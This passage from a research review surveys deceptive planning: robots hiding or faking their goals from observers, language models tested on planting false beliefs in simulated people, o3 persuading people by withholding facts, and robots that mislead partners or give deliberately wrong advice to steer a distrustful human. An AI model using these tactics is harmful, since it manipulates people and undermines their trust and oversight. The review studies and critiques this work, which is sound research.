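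Liu and colleagues represent each destination by a *candidate reward function*. In their path-planning tests, each function gives 10,000 for reaching one destination and subtracts 1 for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal one. The observer knows all the functions and sees every move but doesn't know which function the robot is maximizing.

### The deceptive MDP

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) introduced the formal model. In the form that later papers use, a *deceptive MDP* is an ordinary MDP with three additions: a set of candidate reward functions that includes the real one, a set of beliefs the observer might hold, and a *belief-induced reward* L(s, a, s′, b). The robot maximizes L instead of its real reward. The model is close to an OAMDP whose types are the candidate reward functions. Despite the name, the definition does not require L to favour deception,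 and a designer could write a legibility reward in the same form.

Ornik and Topcu's main example is a robber on a grid with three banks, only one of which he wants to rob. The police hold a single guess about which one. After each of his moves, they keep their guess with probability 1 − p. Otherwise they switch to a bank he has just moved closer to, choosing at random if there are several. At his target, the robber earns 10 per step while the police are wrong and loses 10 per step while they are right. He earns nothing elsewhere.

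Value iteration here runs over states that pair the robber's square with the police's guess about which bank he is targeting. If he reaches his bank while their guess is wrong, each further step he stays there is evidence that it is his target, and the police work this out with probability p per step. If p is 0.2, he gets five profitable steps on average, worth 50 in total. Once the police know, he loses 10 for every step he stays.

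The police never act in this model. L stands in for whatever they would do if they guessed correctly, and the robber gains nothing if they guess wrong while he is elsewhere. Liu and colleagues want the robot to hide its goal throughout the journey, so they suggest a weighted sum of the real reward and some measure of deception, similar to Miura and Zilberstein's sum of task and belief rewards.

The weight is hard to choose because the two parts are on different scales. More seriously, the measure of deception depends on how the observer reasons, which an adversary has no reason to reveal.

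Ornik and Topcu list three things the robber may not know: what the police currently think, how they update their guess, and how their guess affects his reward. He can handle the first by averaging over their possible guesses, and the other two by planning for the worst case. Instead of maximizing L, Liu and colleagues propose two simpler rules for choosing actions.

### Two ways to hide

The first rule is the *ambiguity model*. For each candidate i, the robot adds up how much value its moves so far have wasted:

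Δᵢ = Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′))

A perfectly efficient path to destination i has a Δᵢ of 0, and a wasteful one has a negative Δᵢ. If all destinations start out equally likely, the observer's belief in destination i is proportional to exp(Δᵢ). The robot picks the action that maximizes the entropy of the observer's beliefs over all destinations.

Suppose the driver's route so far has wasted 1 unit for each of the three possible destinations. The observer gives each destination a probability of one third, so the entropy of her belief is 1.58 bits. If the next turn wastes 3 more units for destination 1 and nothing for the others, her belief in destination 1 falls to about 2 per cent and the entropy falls to 1.14 bits. The robot would prefer a road that fits all three destinations, if there is one.

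To ensure progress, Liu and colleagues let the robot choose only actions that didn't take it farther from its real destination. The robot still sometimes zigzagged to keep every destination plausible. They fixed this by dropping a false destination from the calculation whenever the next move would lead away from it.

In practice, the ambiguity rule's formula models an observer who expects efficient behaviour and doesn't suspect that the robot is hiding anything, although Liu and colleagues say that neither rule has an explicit model of the observer.

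The second rule is the *irrationality model*, under which the robot makes moves that don't fit any destination well. It scores each action as

(1 − α) × Q′ + α × (1 − max Δᵢ)

where Q′ is the action's value for the real destination, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term grows as the path becomes wasteful even for the destination it suits best. It has no upper limit, so it can outweigh Q′ even when α is fairly small. On one map with α at 0.3, the robot moved away from both destinations and spent some time in a corner before setting off.

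### How well the robots hid

Liu and colleagues tested both rules on 40 path-planning maps with three or five destinations and on 10 levels of the video game Pacman. The observer was an algorithm that compares the path so far with efficient paths to each destination. They scored deception by subtracting the algorithm's belief in the true destination from its belief in the most likely false one, then averaging the difference over the path. A positive score means simulation of a false goal, because the observer favours a false destination on average.

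| Robot | Average deception score |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 |
| Irrationality, higher α | −0.009 |

All three deceptive robots scored significantly higher than the honest one. (The paper gives the higher α as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another.) But every score was below zero, so on average the algorithm still favoured the true destination. The deceptive robots only reduced its lead over the false ones, as one would expect from dissimulation.

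The most deceptive robot took the longest paths, sometimes more than four times as long as the efficient path. The ambiguity robot arrived in fewer moves than either irrationality robot. Every robot's goal became easier to infer as it moved, because its path had to end at the real destination. Deception was easier in Pacman than in path planning, which Liu and colleagues attribute to path planning having only a single reward at the end.

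They then tested 69 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Four robots on 40 maps gave 160 paths, and cutting each one off at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length gave 480 partial paths. Each participant saw 38 of these and estimated how likely each destination was. The participants knew that the robot might be hiding its destination, a possibility the algorithm did not account for.

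After a quarter of the path, people guessed the robot's destination with close to chance accuracy. Overall, they were less accurate than the algorithm, even with the honest robot. The deceptive robots generally reduced their accuracy further, especially on maps with five destinations. The exception was the ambiguity robot on maps with three destinations. At the 75 per cent mark, people were more accurate with it than with the honest robot by less than 3 percentage points, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to noise.

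The honest robot also got a positive deception score early in its path. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected a trick and bet against the destination it seemed to be heading for. But random guessing would also give a positive score on average, because the score compares belief in the true destination with belief in whichever false one gets the most. If someone bets everything on one of three destinations at random, the score is +1 two times in three and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.33. With five destinations, the average is +0.6. A positive score may therefore mean only that people didn't know the destination yet, so the comparison with the honest robot is better evidence of deception than a positive score alone.

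### An observer who learns

On a given map, the ambiguity robot takes much the same path every time. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* examines what happens when the observer watches 400 journeys instead of one. The observer is a neural network first trained on honest, efficient paths. On each journey, it sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the path and assigns a probability to each of five goals. It is then updated using the full path and the true goal. The robot receives the network's probabilities.

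The ambiguity path hides the goal well at first, because the network has been trained only on efficient robots. But the path hardly changes from one journey to the next, so the network learns to associate its first moves with the goal. By the last journey, the network identifies the true goal early on.

In the researchers' tests, a robot retrained after every journey, with a reward that depended on the network's latest prediction, also lost its deceptive effect. The robot adapts to the observer it has just faced, but the observer has learned something new by the next journey. The researchers call this delay *adaptation lag*, and it built up over the 400 journeys.

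Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP) adds a bonus to the usual step penalties when the robot reaches its goal. The bonus is proportional to 1 − P(true goal), where P(true goal) is the probability the network assigns to the robot's true goal. The training objective also penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction and equal odds on every goal.

These two terms favour different outcomes. The bonus is largest when the observer is certain of a false goal, which is simulation. The penalty disappears only when the observer assigns each of the five goals a probability of 20 per cent, which is dissimulation, and the robot then gets only 80 per cent of the full bonus. Which outcome earns the robot more reward depends on the weight of the penalty, which the paper's list of settings omits.

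The robot still adjusts its policy after each journey, but DeMP also revises the starting point for those adjustments after every second journey. It looks for a starting point from which the robot, after adjusting, will do well against the observer as she is by then. Revising the starting point after every journey made DeMP perform about as well as simple retraining, and revising it too rarely also made the results slightly worse.

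Each test ran 100 times, on grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares. Throughout the 400 journeys, the network gave the true goal a lower probability under DeMP than under any other method. DeMP's paths were slightly longer and became more varied over time. In another test, pirates chased the robot by heading for whichever goal the network rated most likely. DeMP had the lowest capture rate, but its rate also rose as the network gained experience, so DeMP slowed the loss of deception but didn't stop it.

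DeMP's advantage is clearer than the reason for it. In the researchers' proof, the advantage comes from a term that measures how the robot's path affects what the observer will learn next. But the formula they give for updating the robot omits this term, and the experiments use an even simpler version. The robot also benefits from finding out after each journey what the observer believed, which few adversaries would reveal.

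There is some evidence that varying the deception helps a robot deceive people. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019), a simulated robot that chose adaptively among several deceptive paths kept deceiving people over multiple interactions, and did so better than one that picked its deceptive paths at random.

### An observer who suspects

An observer who suspects deception from the start doesn't need 400 journeys to see through it. Suppose there are two goals, A and B. An honest robot's first step is towards its real goal with probability 0.8, and a deceptive robot's is towards the other goal with the same probability. The observer starts at even odds between the goals and sees a step towards B. If she is sure the robot is honest, she now assigns B a probability of 80 per cent. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is deceptive, she assigns B 65 per cent.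 If she thinks deception and honesty are equally likely, she learns nothing from the step, and if she thinks deception is more likely, the step is evidence for A. A robot that plans for an observer who is sure it is honest will treat the step as a success in every case.

An observer with a copy of the robot's planning software can work out the robot's goal even when her observations fit several goals. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, consider robots whose observers get only coarse information, such as a position reading that doesn't distinguish between neighbouring squares. The robot picks a plan whose observations fit at least k goals. But the observer can run the planner once for each goal and check which run produces the observations she has received.

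A robot can hide its goal by randomizing. It draws a set of k goals that includes its real one, picks one of the k at random, and plans as if that were its goal. It then carries out a plan that reaches its real goal but produces the same observations as the first plan. Even an observer who knows the whole procedure can't identify the real goal with a probability above 1/k. The method depends on the observer's limited view, since two plans that end in different places can't look the same to someone who sees everything.

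Randomizing can also help a robot in full view. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker heading for one of two goals and a defender who knows that he may be deceiving her. At each step, she commits defences to one goal and can't move them later. The attacker wants as few defences as possible at his real goal. His reward has no term for her beliefs, which affect it only through where she puts the defences.

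Rostobaya and colleagues construct an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. If a step brings the attacker closer than he has been before to the goal that was more likely at the outset, the defender defends that goal with a probability equal to the new progress divided by the length of the step. Otherwise she defends the other goal. Each unit of new progress therefore adds one unit to the likelier goal's expected defences. Whatever detours he takes, an attacker who really wants that goal faces expected defences at least equal to his shortest distance from it, which is 15 in their example.

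Only an attacker with the less likely goal benefits from deception. In the example, the two goals have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker with the less likely goal faces expected defences of only 6. He follows a route that an attacker with the likelier goal might also take. To keep that route ambiguous, an attacker with the likelier goal leaves it early with probability 1/3 and stays on it longer with probability 2/3. The probability that an attacker has the likelier goal and stays on the route is therefore 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as the prior probability of the less likely goal. A defender who sees someone still on the route after the first turning then considers both goals equally likely.

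Rostobaya and colleagues also tested fixed paths planned for an unsuspecting observer, on random 20 × 20 grids. Ambiguous paths kept both goals plausible, while exaggerated paths headed for the false goal first. Against the equilibrium defender, the ambiguous paths did better than the exaggerated ones, but both did worse than the equilibrium strategy. So the best amount of deception depends on the map and the attacker's position, and is sometimes zero.

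Suspicion helped the defender surprisingly little in their main example. Against the equilibrium attacker, she placed an average of 11.4 units at the true target, while a defender who expected efficient behaviour placed 11. An attacker who knew that the second defender was unsuspecting could presumably have exploited her further. Even models that let the observer intervene often keep her unsuspecting. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), for example, she acts on her beliefs, and the robot needs no separate reward for deception, but she still assumes that its movements aren't meant to deceive her.

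### One friend and one enemy

A robot may have to inform one observer and mislead another with the same movements, like a footballer who signals to a teammate while feinting past an opponent. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) shows that this is possible if the two observers have different sensors.

In one example, two factories hold two packages each, and a truck will deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can read barcodes that show which factory a package came from, while a hostile observer can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer can narrow the six pairs to four. If it takes both packages from factory A, the friendly observer knows exactly which pair it has. The hostile observer is left with all six possibilities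 in both cases.

Each observer's belief here is a set of possibilities without probabilities. She rules out a possibility only if it contradicts what she has seen, so an inefficient route doesn't count as evidence. With n candidate goals, the score of a plan is

(goals left for the hostile observer − goals left for the friendly observer) / (n − 1)

Taking one package from each factory scores (6 − 4)/5, or 0.4, and taking both from factory A scores (6 − 1)/5, or 1. These two plans deliver different packages, so the truck in the example can choose its goal. In the formal model, the goal is fixed and the robot can choose only how to reach it. The score depends on how many goals are left at the end of the plan, so the robot gains nothing by informing its friend early.

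Kulkarni and colleagues also let the designer limit how many goals each observer still considers possible, such as at least k for the hostile observer and at most j for the friendly one. If all goals are equally likely, the hostile observer then has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the real goal, and the friendly observer has at least a 1/j chance. A hostile observer who could rerun the planner would seem to threaten the 1/k guarantee, as she does when she is the only observer.

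They tested two planning methods on six kinds of problem, with 30 problems of each kind. Integer programming finds the best plan of a given length, but it could handle only the three simpler kinds, such as an 8 × 8 grid. A heuristic search that stops once it meets the limits was faster and also worked on the three harder kinds, with average scores of 0.26 for stacking blocks and 0.24 and 0.36 for two kinds of delivery problem. With five candidate goals, a score of 0.25 means the hostile observer is left with just one more possible goal than the friendly one. Planning for only one of the two observers gave lower scores.

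### Staying out of sight

The observers may also differ in where they can see. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) give each observer a visible region of an open plane and a weight between −1 and 1, positive for a friendly observer and negative for a hostile one. An observer's *legibility score* is her average belief in the true goal over the part of the path she sees, with earlier moments counting for more. The robot should maximize the score for friendly observers and one minus the score for hostile ones, each multiplied by the absolute value of the observer's weight.

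The DUBIOUS planner has two strategies for dealing with a hostile observer. With the decoy strategy, the robot moves as if heading for a chosen false goal while she can see it. With the avoidance strategy, the planner adds a penalty for entering her region. The table gives the scores from simulations. The last column is the hostile observer's belief in the decoy goal, averaged in the same way.

| Setting | Path | Friendly observer, true goal | Hostile observer, true goal | Hostile observer, decoy goal |
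|---|---|---|---|---|
| One friendly observer | Straight | 0.440 | – | – |
| | Legible, ignoring her field of view | 0.333 | – | – |
| | DUBIOUS | 0.452 | – | – |
| One hostile observer | Straight | – | 0.440 | 0.128 |
| | Decoy, ignoring her field of view | – | 0.349 | 0.189 |
| | DUBIOUS, decoy | – | 0.266 | 0.313 |
| | DUBIOUS, avoidance | – | 0 | – |
| Partly overlapping regions | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.057 |
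| | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 | 0.021 |
| | DUBIOUS, avoidance | 0.540 | 0 | – |
| Goals in opposite directions | Straight | – | 0.676 | 0.069 |
| | DUBIOUS, decoy | – | 0.234 | 0.086 |
| Friendly region (weight 1) inside hostile region (−0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.190 |
| | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.227 |
| Hostile region (−1) inside friendly region (0.25) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.051 |
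| | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.152 |

In the first setting, a path that would be highly legible to someone who saw all of it does worse than a straight line, because most of it lies outside the observer's field of view. DUBIOUS keeps the robot in view for longer but does only 0.012 better than the straight line, because staying in view means moving towards the wrong goals.

Yammanuru and colleagues highlight the setting with partly overlapping regions, where avoiding the hostile observer works better than using a decoy. The robot can cross the friendly observer's region and then go around the hostile observer's. The friendly observer learns just as much as with the decoy path (0.540 against 0.539), and the hostile observer sees nothing. The decoy path crosses the hostile region only briefly, so the robot has little time to build up a false belief. The hostile observer believes in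 the decoy goal even less than when the robot takes a straight line.

Avoidance doesn't work when the goals lie in opposite directions and the robot must cross the hostile region to reach its own goal. Its best option is to cross quickly in a straight line, which is also the most legible path. A decoy works much better here, cutting the score for the true goal from 0.676 to 0.234. For several steps midway, the observer is almost certain that the robot is heading for the decoy.

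Avoidance scores 0 because Yammanuru and colleagues assume that an observer who never sees the robot gives the true goal a probability of 0. Under Bayes' rule she would keep her initial belief, which is one third if there are three equally likely goals. Avoidance would then score 0.333 in the overlapping setting, and the decoy's 0.294 would be better. With four goals, avoidance would score 0.25 and would still win. Which strategy wins therefore depends partly on how one scores an observer who has seen nothing. Designers should prefer a decoy that works if they want the observer to be wrong, and avoidance if they only want to give nothing away.

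If one region lies entirely inside the other, the robot can't treat the two observers very differently. Both decoy paths leave them with almost the same belief in the true goal, and the friendly observer ends up less well informed than with a straight line. That loss is reasonable when the hostile observer has the larger weight, but not when the friendly observer does. In the latter case, the straight line, which ignores both observers, scores 0.431 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.442), or about 0.57, on the paper's objective, while the path that DUBIOUS found scores only 0.54. DUBIOUS optimizes a somewhat different formula, which rewards belief in the decoy goal.

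## Language-model agents told to bring about a belief

Most of the robots described so far plan with an explicit model of the observer. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead receive its goal in words, such as "Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room". It then has to work out for itself what would make her believe that. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, 2026) tested how well six models could do this by moving people and objects, without talking to anyone.

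Their tasks reverse the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with children. In the original, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Someone then moves the marble to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. In the new version, the model moves the marble and is told to leave Sally believing it is still in the basket.

Planning towards goals of this kind is called *epistemic planning*. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) explains that such goals can refer to the state of the world, to what agents know or believe about it, and to what they believe about each other's beliefs. In effect, the model gets a belief-dependent reward of 1 if every statement in the goal is true at the end, and 0 otherwise. The beliefs are statements without probabilities.

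### What the characters can see

All the characters and objects start in the same room. The model has six actions. It can send a person into a room or take her out of one, put an object into a container or take it out, carry an object to another room, and change a property of an object, such as a laptop's charge. It can also move itself. The other characters go wherever the model sends them and otherwise do nothing.

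The instructions for human participants spell out what each character learns:

- She sees everything that happens in her own room and nothing that happens elsewhere.
- When she enters a room, she sees the current state of everything in it.
- She can't see inside containers, so she knows what is in one only if she watched it go in.
- She never guesses. If she has seen nothing new, she keeps her old belief.

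The simulator also tracks beliefs about beliefs, using rules from ExploreToM, an earlier test presented in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024). If Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone in the kitchen believes that the others there know she has left, and that nobody outside knows. People outside assume that nothing has changed. ExploreToM also allows private messages, secret onlookers and people distracted by their phones, but the six actions here include none of these. The model can therefore work out what everyone believes from its own past actions.

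### True, false and nested beliefs

One true-belief goal is "Liam believes Ava is in the break room, Ava is in the break room". Two moves achieve it:

1. Send Liam to the break room.
2. Send Ava there too, so that he sees her arrive.

Sending only Ava would make the second half of the goal true but not the first. Liam would see that she had left, but not where she had gone.

In a false-belief goal from the participants' instructions, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, thinking that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in the reception. This takes three stages:

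1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria. She still believes that the laptop is in the break room.
3. Move the laptop to the reception.

If the model swaps the last two stages, Olivia sees the laptop being taken away and the plan fails. The plan also fails if a later part of the task takes her through the reception, where she would see the laptop. The model therefore has to limit what she sees until the task ends. It would not have to do this if the belief were true, because a second look would only confirm it.

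False beliefs about containers last longer. If Olivia sees the laptop go into a drawer and the model moves it to a filing cabinet while she is out, she will still believe it is in the drawer when she returns.

Beliefs about beliefs depend on who was watching together. Suppose Liam should wrongly think that Olivia believes the laptop's charge is 50 per cent, when she knows that it is 100:

1. With both of them in the room, set the charge to 50. Each sees it, and knows that the other has seen it.
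2. Send Liam out.
3. Set the charge to 100 in front of Olivia.

Olivia's belief about the laptop is now true, and Liam's belief about her belief is false. If the model then sends Olivia out and sets the charge to 75, her belief about the laptop becomes false too.

A belief about the world can be true or false, and a belief about a belief can be true or false at each of its two levels, which gives six forms in all. Each form can concern an object's room, a person's room, an object's container or an object's property, so there are 24 *base goals*. The *size* of a task is the number of base goals the model must achieve together. Slater and colleagues used all 24 single goals, 64 pairs and 32 triples, and set each in five places, including a military base and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. They class a task as true-belief only if it contains no false belief at any level, so 160 tasks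 are true-belief and 440 are false-belief.

### How the models and people did

The last column of the table comes from a question-and-answer version of the false-belief tasks. The model reads a story in which the goal comes about and must correctly answer a question about each part of the goal.

| | Date of version | True-belief tasks | False-belief tasks | Questions about false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
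| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | – | 89% | 55% | – |

The newest of these models dates from September 2025, and there seem to be no published results for later models on this test.

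Claude 3 Haiku passed 141 of the 160 true-belief tasks but only 1 of the 440 false-belief tasks. Slater and colleagues argue that true-belief tasks require some grasp of other minds, because the model must make sure the right people are watching. But a model can often do this by gathering everyone in one room and doing everything in front of them. The two oldest models also did better on these tasks than three of the newer ones, which suggests that true-belief scores measure little of a model's grasp of other minds.

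Slater and colleagues call the lower scores on false beliefs a positive signal for alignment, since models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. This is weak reassurance. They also point out that GPT-5, the best model at inducing false beliefs, was only 8 percentage points worse at inducing them than at inducing true ones. People were 35 points worse, so the lower scores probably reflect the difficulty of inducing false beliefs rather than reluctance to do so.

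The human scores come from 40 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each passed two simple practice tasks and then attempted 15 tasks. The models worked in text, but people saw a picture of the rooms and moved things by dragging them, because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text. GPT-5 was the only model to beat people on false beliefs. The difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant.

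Slater and colleagues did not include a conventional planner as a baseline, although one could probably solve these tasks. Beliefs in the tasks nest only two deep, and many epistemic planners limit nesting depth, which lets some of them translate the problem into ordinary planning. The story written for each question-and-answer version also shows that the goal is achievable.

Tasks with more base goals were harder. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, each extra base goal cut the odds of passing a false-belief task by about 59 per cent. Given its overall score, this implies pass rates of roughly 70 per cent for tasks with one goal, 49 per cent for two and 28 per cent for three. GPT-5 passed between 60 and 70 per cent of tasks with three goals, and 140 of 240 additional tasks with four or five. Whether a belief was about the world or about another belief mattered less. The newer models and people did about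 equally well on both, while the older models did worse on beliefs about beliefs.

Scores also changed with the setting, although the settings differed only in the names of people, places and things. Slater and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to context than people are, and may be relying on associations between words. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5's score on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across the five settings, which chance alone could produce with 88 tasks in each. On true-belief tasks, the standard deviation was about 10 points, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

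### Where the plans go wrong

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in more than four-fifths of the false-belief tasks, but brought about the beliefs in only a third to a half. These models could usually follow who believed what in a finished story, so many of their failures probably came from errors in planning the steps, though Slater and colleagues did not analyse the mistakes.

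GPT-5 did about equally well at acting and at answering questions, but often on different tasks. It passed 74 tasks by acting despite failing the questions, and failed 62 despite answering the questions correctly. This may be because a model that acts can choose a simple sequence of events, whereas one that answers questions has to follow the story it is given.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined mistakes directly in a related test with newer models, including GPT-5.4. Small teams of agents, usually three, share a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The goals include statements such as "A knows that B knows that the fridge is open", which can have up to three levels of knowledge. Only the physical part of a goal counts towards success, and the statements about knowledge become questions at the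 end. The test therefore measures whether agents can act on what others know, not whether they can bring about a given belief.

Of 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues checked by hand, 37 came from poor coordination over who knew what. In 8 cases, an agent did the physical work, such as opening a fridge, but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know found out. In 7, an agent shared a crucial fact only after a partner had acted on a wrong guess, and in 4, agents wasted scarce messages. In other cases, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room that the partner couldn't enter. The closest equivalent in the Sally–Anne tasks would be sending Ava to the break room while Liam is somewhere else.

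Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. On their hard tasks, GPT-5.4 passed the knowledge questions in 44 per cent of attempts but succeeded at the task in 3 per cent. But the software that wrote these tasks worked mainly from examples that current models had failed, so the low success rates were partly a result of how the tasks were made. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both measures, and Gemini-Flash scored higher on task success (42.5 per cent) than on the knowledge questions (27.5 per cent).

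### Skill and inclination

GPT-5's 80 per cent result shows that it can often plan a sequence of events that leaves a simulated person with a specified false belief. But the simulated people are unusually easy to manage, because they go where they are told, never become suspicious and have no beliefs that the model can't work out.

Finding out what someone believes can be much harder for a language model than using that information. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. o3 had to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The target lacked four relevant facts. Two would win it over, but if it learned all four, it would choose a different proposal. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only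 to relevant facts. When o3 could see what the target knew and valued, it did very well. When it had to find out by asking, it did no better than chance, even though the target answered truthfully. People did moderately well in both conditions.

When the targets were human, however, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, with a statistically significant lead when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded through rhetoric, without reasoning explicitly about what the target knew. A language model can therefore change someone's beliefs without planning carefully around them, and a model that scores poorly on a planning test might still be able to mislead people.

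A model could use the planning skill to help or to harm. Slater and colleagues imagine an assistant that highlights current flight data so that its user realizes a friend's plane will be late. They also imagine an agent that frames another agent for its own misconduct by making misleading evidence easy to find.

The test doesn't show whether a model would do either unasked. Every task specifies which beliefs the model should bring about but gives no reason for wanting them. Nobody in the simulation gains or loses anything from a false belief, and the model has no honest alternative that would also pass. The scores also can't reveal a reluctance to deceive, because a model that refused a task would get the same zero as one that lost track of the laptop. To measure inclination, researchers would have to give the model another goal that it could reach with or without misleading someone, and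 see which it chose.

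## Robots whose partner acts on what she believes

In the Sally–Anne tasks, Olivia and Liam went wherever the language model sent them, regardless of what they believed. A person who chooses her own actions acts on her beliefs, so a robot can earn more reward by changing those beliefs, even if it is rewarded only for the task and not for what she believes.

Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh set out the basic model in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*. At each step, the human and the robot act at the same time, and their two actions determine the next state. Each has a reward with its own parameter θ, such as the penalty for effort. The robot knows both parameters, while the human has to infer the robot's from what it does. The robot's best action depends on how it expects her to reason, and Losey and Sadigh compare four assumptions:

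- **Conservative:** she already knows the robot's θ, and both sides play an equilibrium.
- **Optimistic:** she will believe in whatever θ suits the robot.
- **Rational:** she knows that the robot takes her beliefs into account, and she allows for this when she interprets its actions.
- **Trusting:** she learns from the robot's actions but thinks it behaves like the conservative robot, so she never suspects it of trying to influence her.

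The trusting human makes the same mistake as the observer in the keyhole setting. Her mistake makes planning easier, because the robot can predict her next action from the state and her belief.

### One plate or two

In Losey and Sadigh's example, a human and a robot set a table in two steps. At each step, one of them can bring one or two plates. Both earn 1 for every plate on the table at the end, and whoever carries n plates in a step loses θn². The robot's θ is 0.2 and the human's is 0.25.

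Carrying a second plate adds 1 to the reward and 3θ to the penalty, so it is worth doing if θ is below 1/3. The conservative robot carries all four plates and gets 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, while the human does nothing and gets 4.

If the robot brings only one plate, a trusting human concludes that its θ is between 1/3 and 1. If she started by thinking every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, her average estimate is now 2/3, over three times the true value. She brings two plates herself in the second step. The robot's reward rises to 2.8 and hers falls to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

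A rational human realizes that the robot gains from this trick whenever 3 − θ is greater than 4 − 8θ, that is, whenever θ is above 1/7. She therefore infers less from seeing one plate, but her estimate of θ is 4/7, which is still high enough for the trick to work. If she starts out fairly confident that θ is low, one plate no longer convinces her, and the robot carries all four, though it would still mislead a trusting human with the same initial belief.

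Losey and Sadigh then simulated a human and a robot pushing a table to a goal. The human initially estimated the robot's effort penalty at about 0.1, when it was about 5. The robot that assumed a trusting partner began by pulling the table away from the goal, which convinced her that its effort penalty was high, and she took over. The human and the robot both did better than when the robot was conservative or optimistic. This may be because her first estimate was so low that raising it brought it closer to the truth. When the simulated human didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pulling was wasted effort, and the other robots could do better.

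Ten people also balanced a pole on a moving cart with help from a robot, which was meant to keep the pole upright and get the person involved. In half the trials, the robot began by pushing the pole off balance. The pole then stayed upright for less of the time, but people spent more of the time controlling it. Their agreement that the robot wanted the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, but they felt they understood the robot about as well as before, so it had misled them without their noticing. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where robots often help too much. Their robot followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting model, so the study tested the tactic but not the planner.

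### When a shared reward favours saying nothing

A robot may also benefit from keeping its partner uninformed when the two want the same thing. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studied a human and a robot arm that build a tower together and share one reward. The arm is either "capable" and can lift any block, or "confused" and can lift only small ones. One version of the robot maximized only the shared reward, and another also got a bonus for revealing its type.

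Thirteen people built towers with both versions. They identified the type correctly 75 per cent of the time with the bonus and 48 per cent without it, which is no better than guessing. But they scored higher without the bonus. In an online driving task, 30 other people also scored higher overall without it. Neither group clearly preferred one version.

The tower task's scoring helps explain this. Choosing the same block as the robot scored 0.5 and choosing a different one lost 0.5, while a tall block added only 0.1. A capable robot that always picked small blocks was easy to match, and its extra ability was worth little. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that hiding the type was more often optimal when the interaction was short or the human learned slowly.

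### Managing trust

In research on human-robot teams, trust usually means how strongly a person expects the robot to do its job well. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person watched and could step in. Moving the glass earned 3 points and breaking it lost 9, while moving a bottle earned 1 and dropping it lost nothing.

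The robot moved the bottles before the glass to build trust. People stepped in significantly less often than they did with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. When the robot was likely to break the glass, it sometimes dropped bottles on purpose so that an overly trusting person would take the glass herself. This made the robot look worse at handling bottles than it was, but gave the person a more accurate idea of how well it handled glasses.

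A task reward can also lead a robot to destroy trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a human whether to wear heavy protective gear. Her trust is α/(α + β), where α grows by 10 each time the advice proves right and β grows by 20 each time it proves wrong. She follows the advice with probability equal to her trust, and otherwise does the opposite.

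Once her trust is below 50 per cent, the robot gets better results by recommending the wrong action, because she tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. This lowers her trust further and makes her more likely to do the opposite, so the robot can steer her about as well as it could a trusting partner. If the robot instead assumes that a distrustful human uses her own judgement, it gives honest advice.

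To discourage the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for every correct piece of advice. The bonus started at about 30 and faded to almost nothing by the last site. The table shows averages over 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot expected a contrary human, and the arrows show how the averages changed with the bonus.

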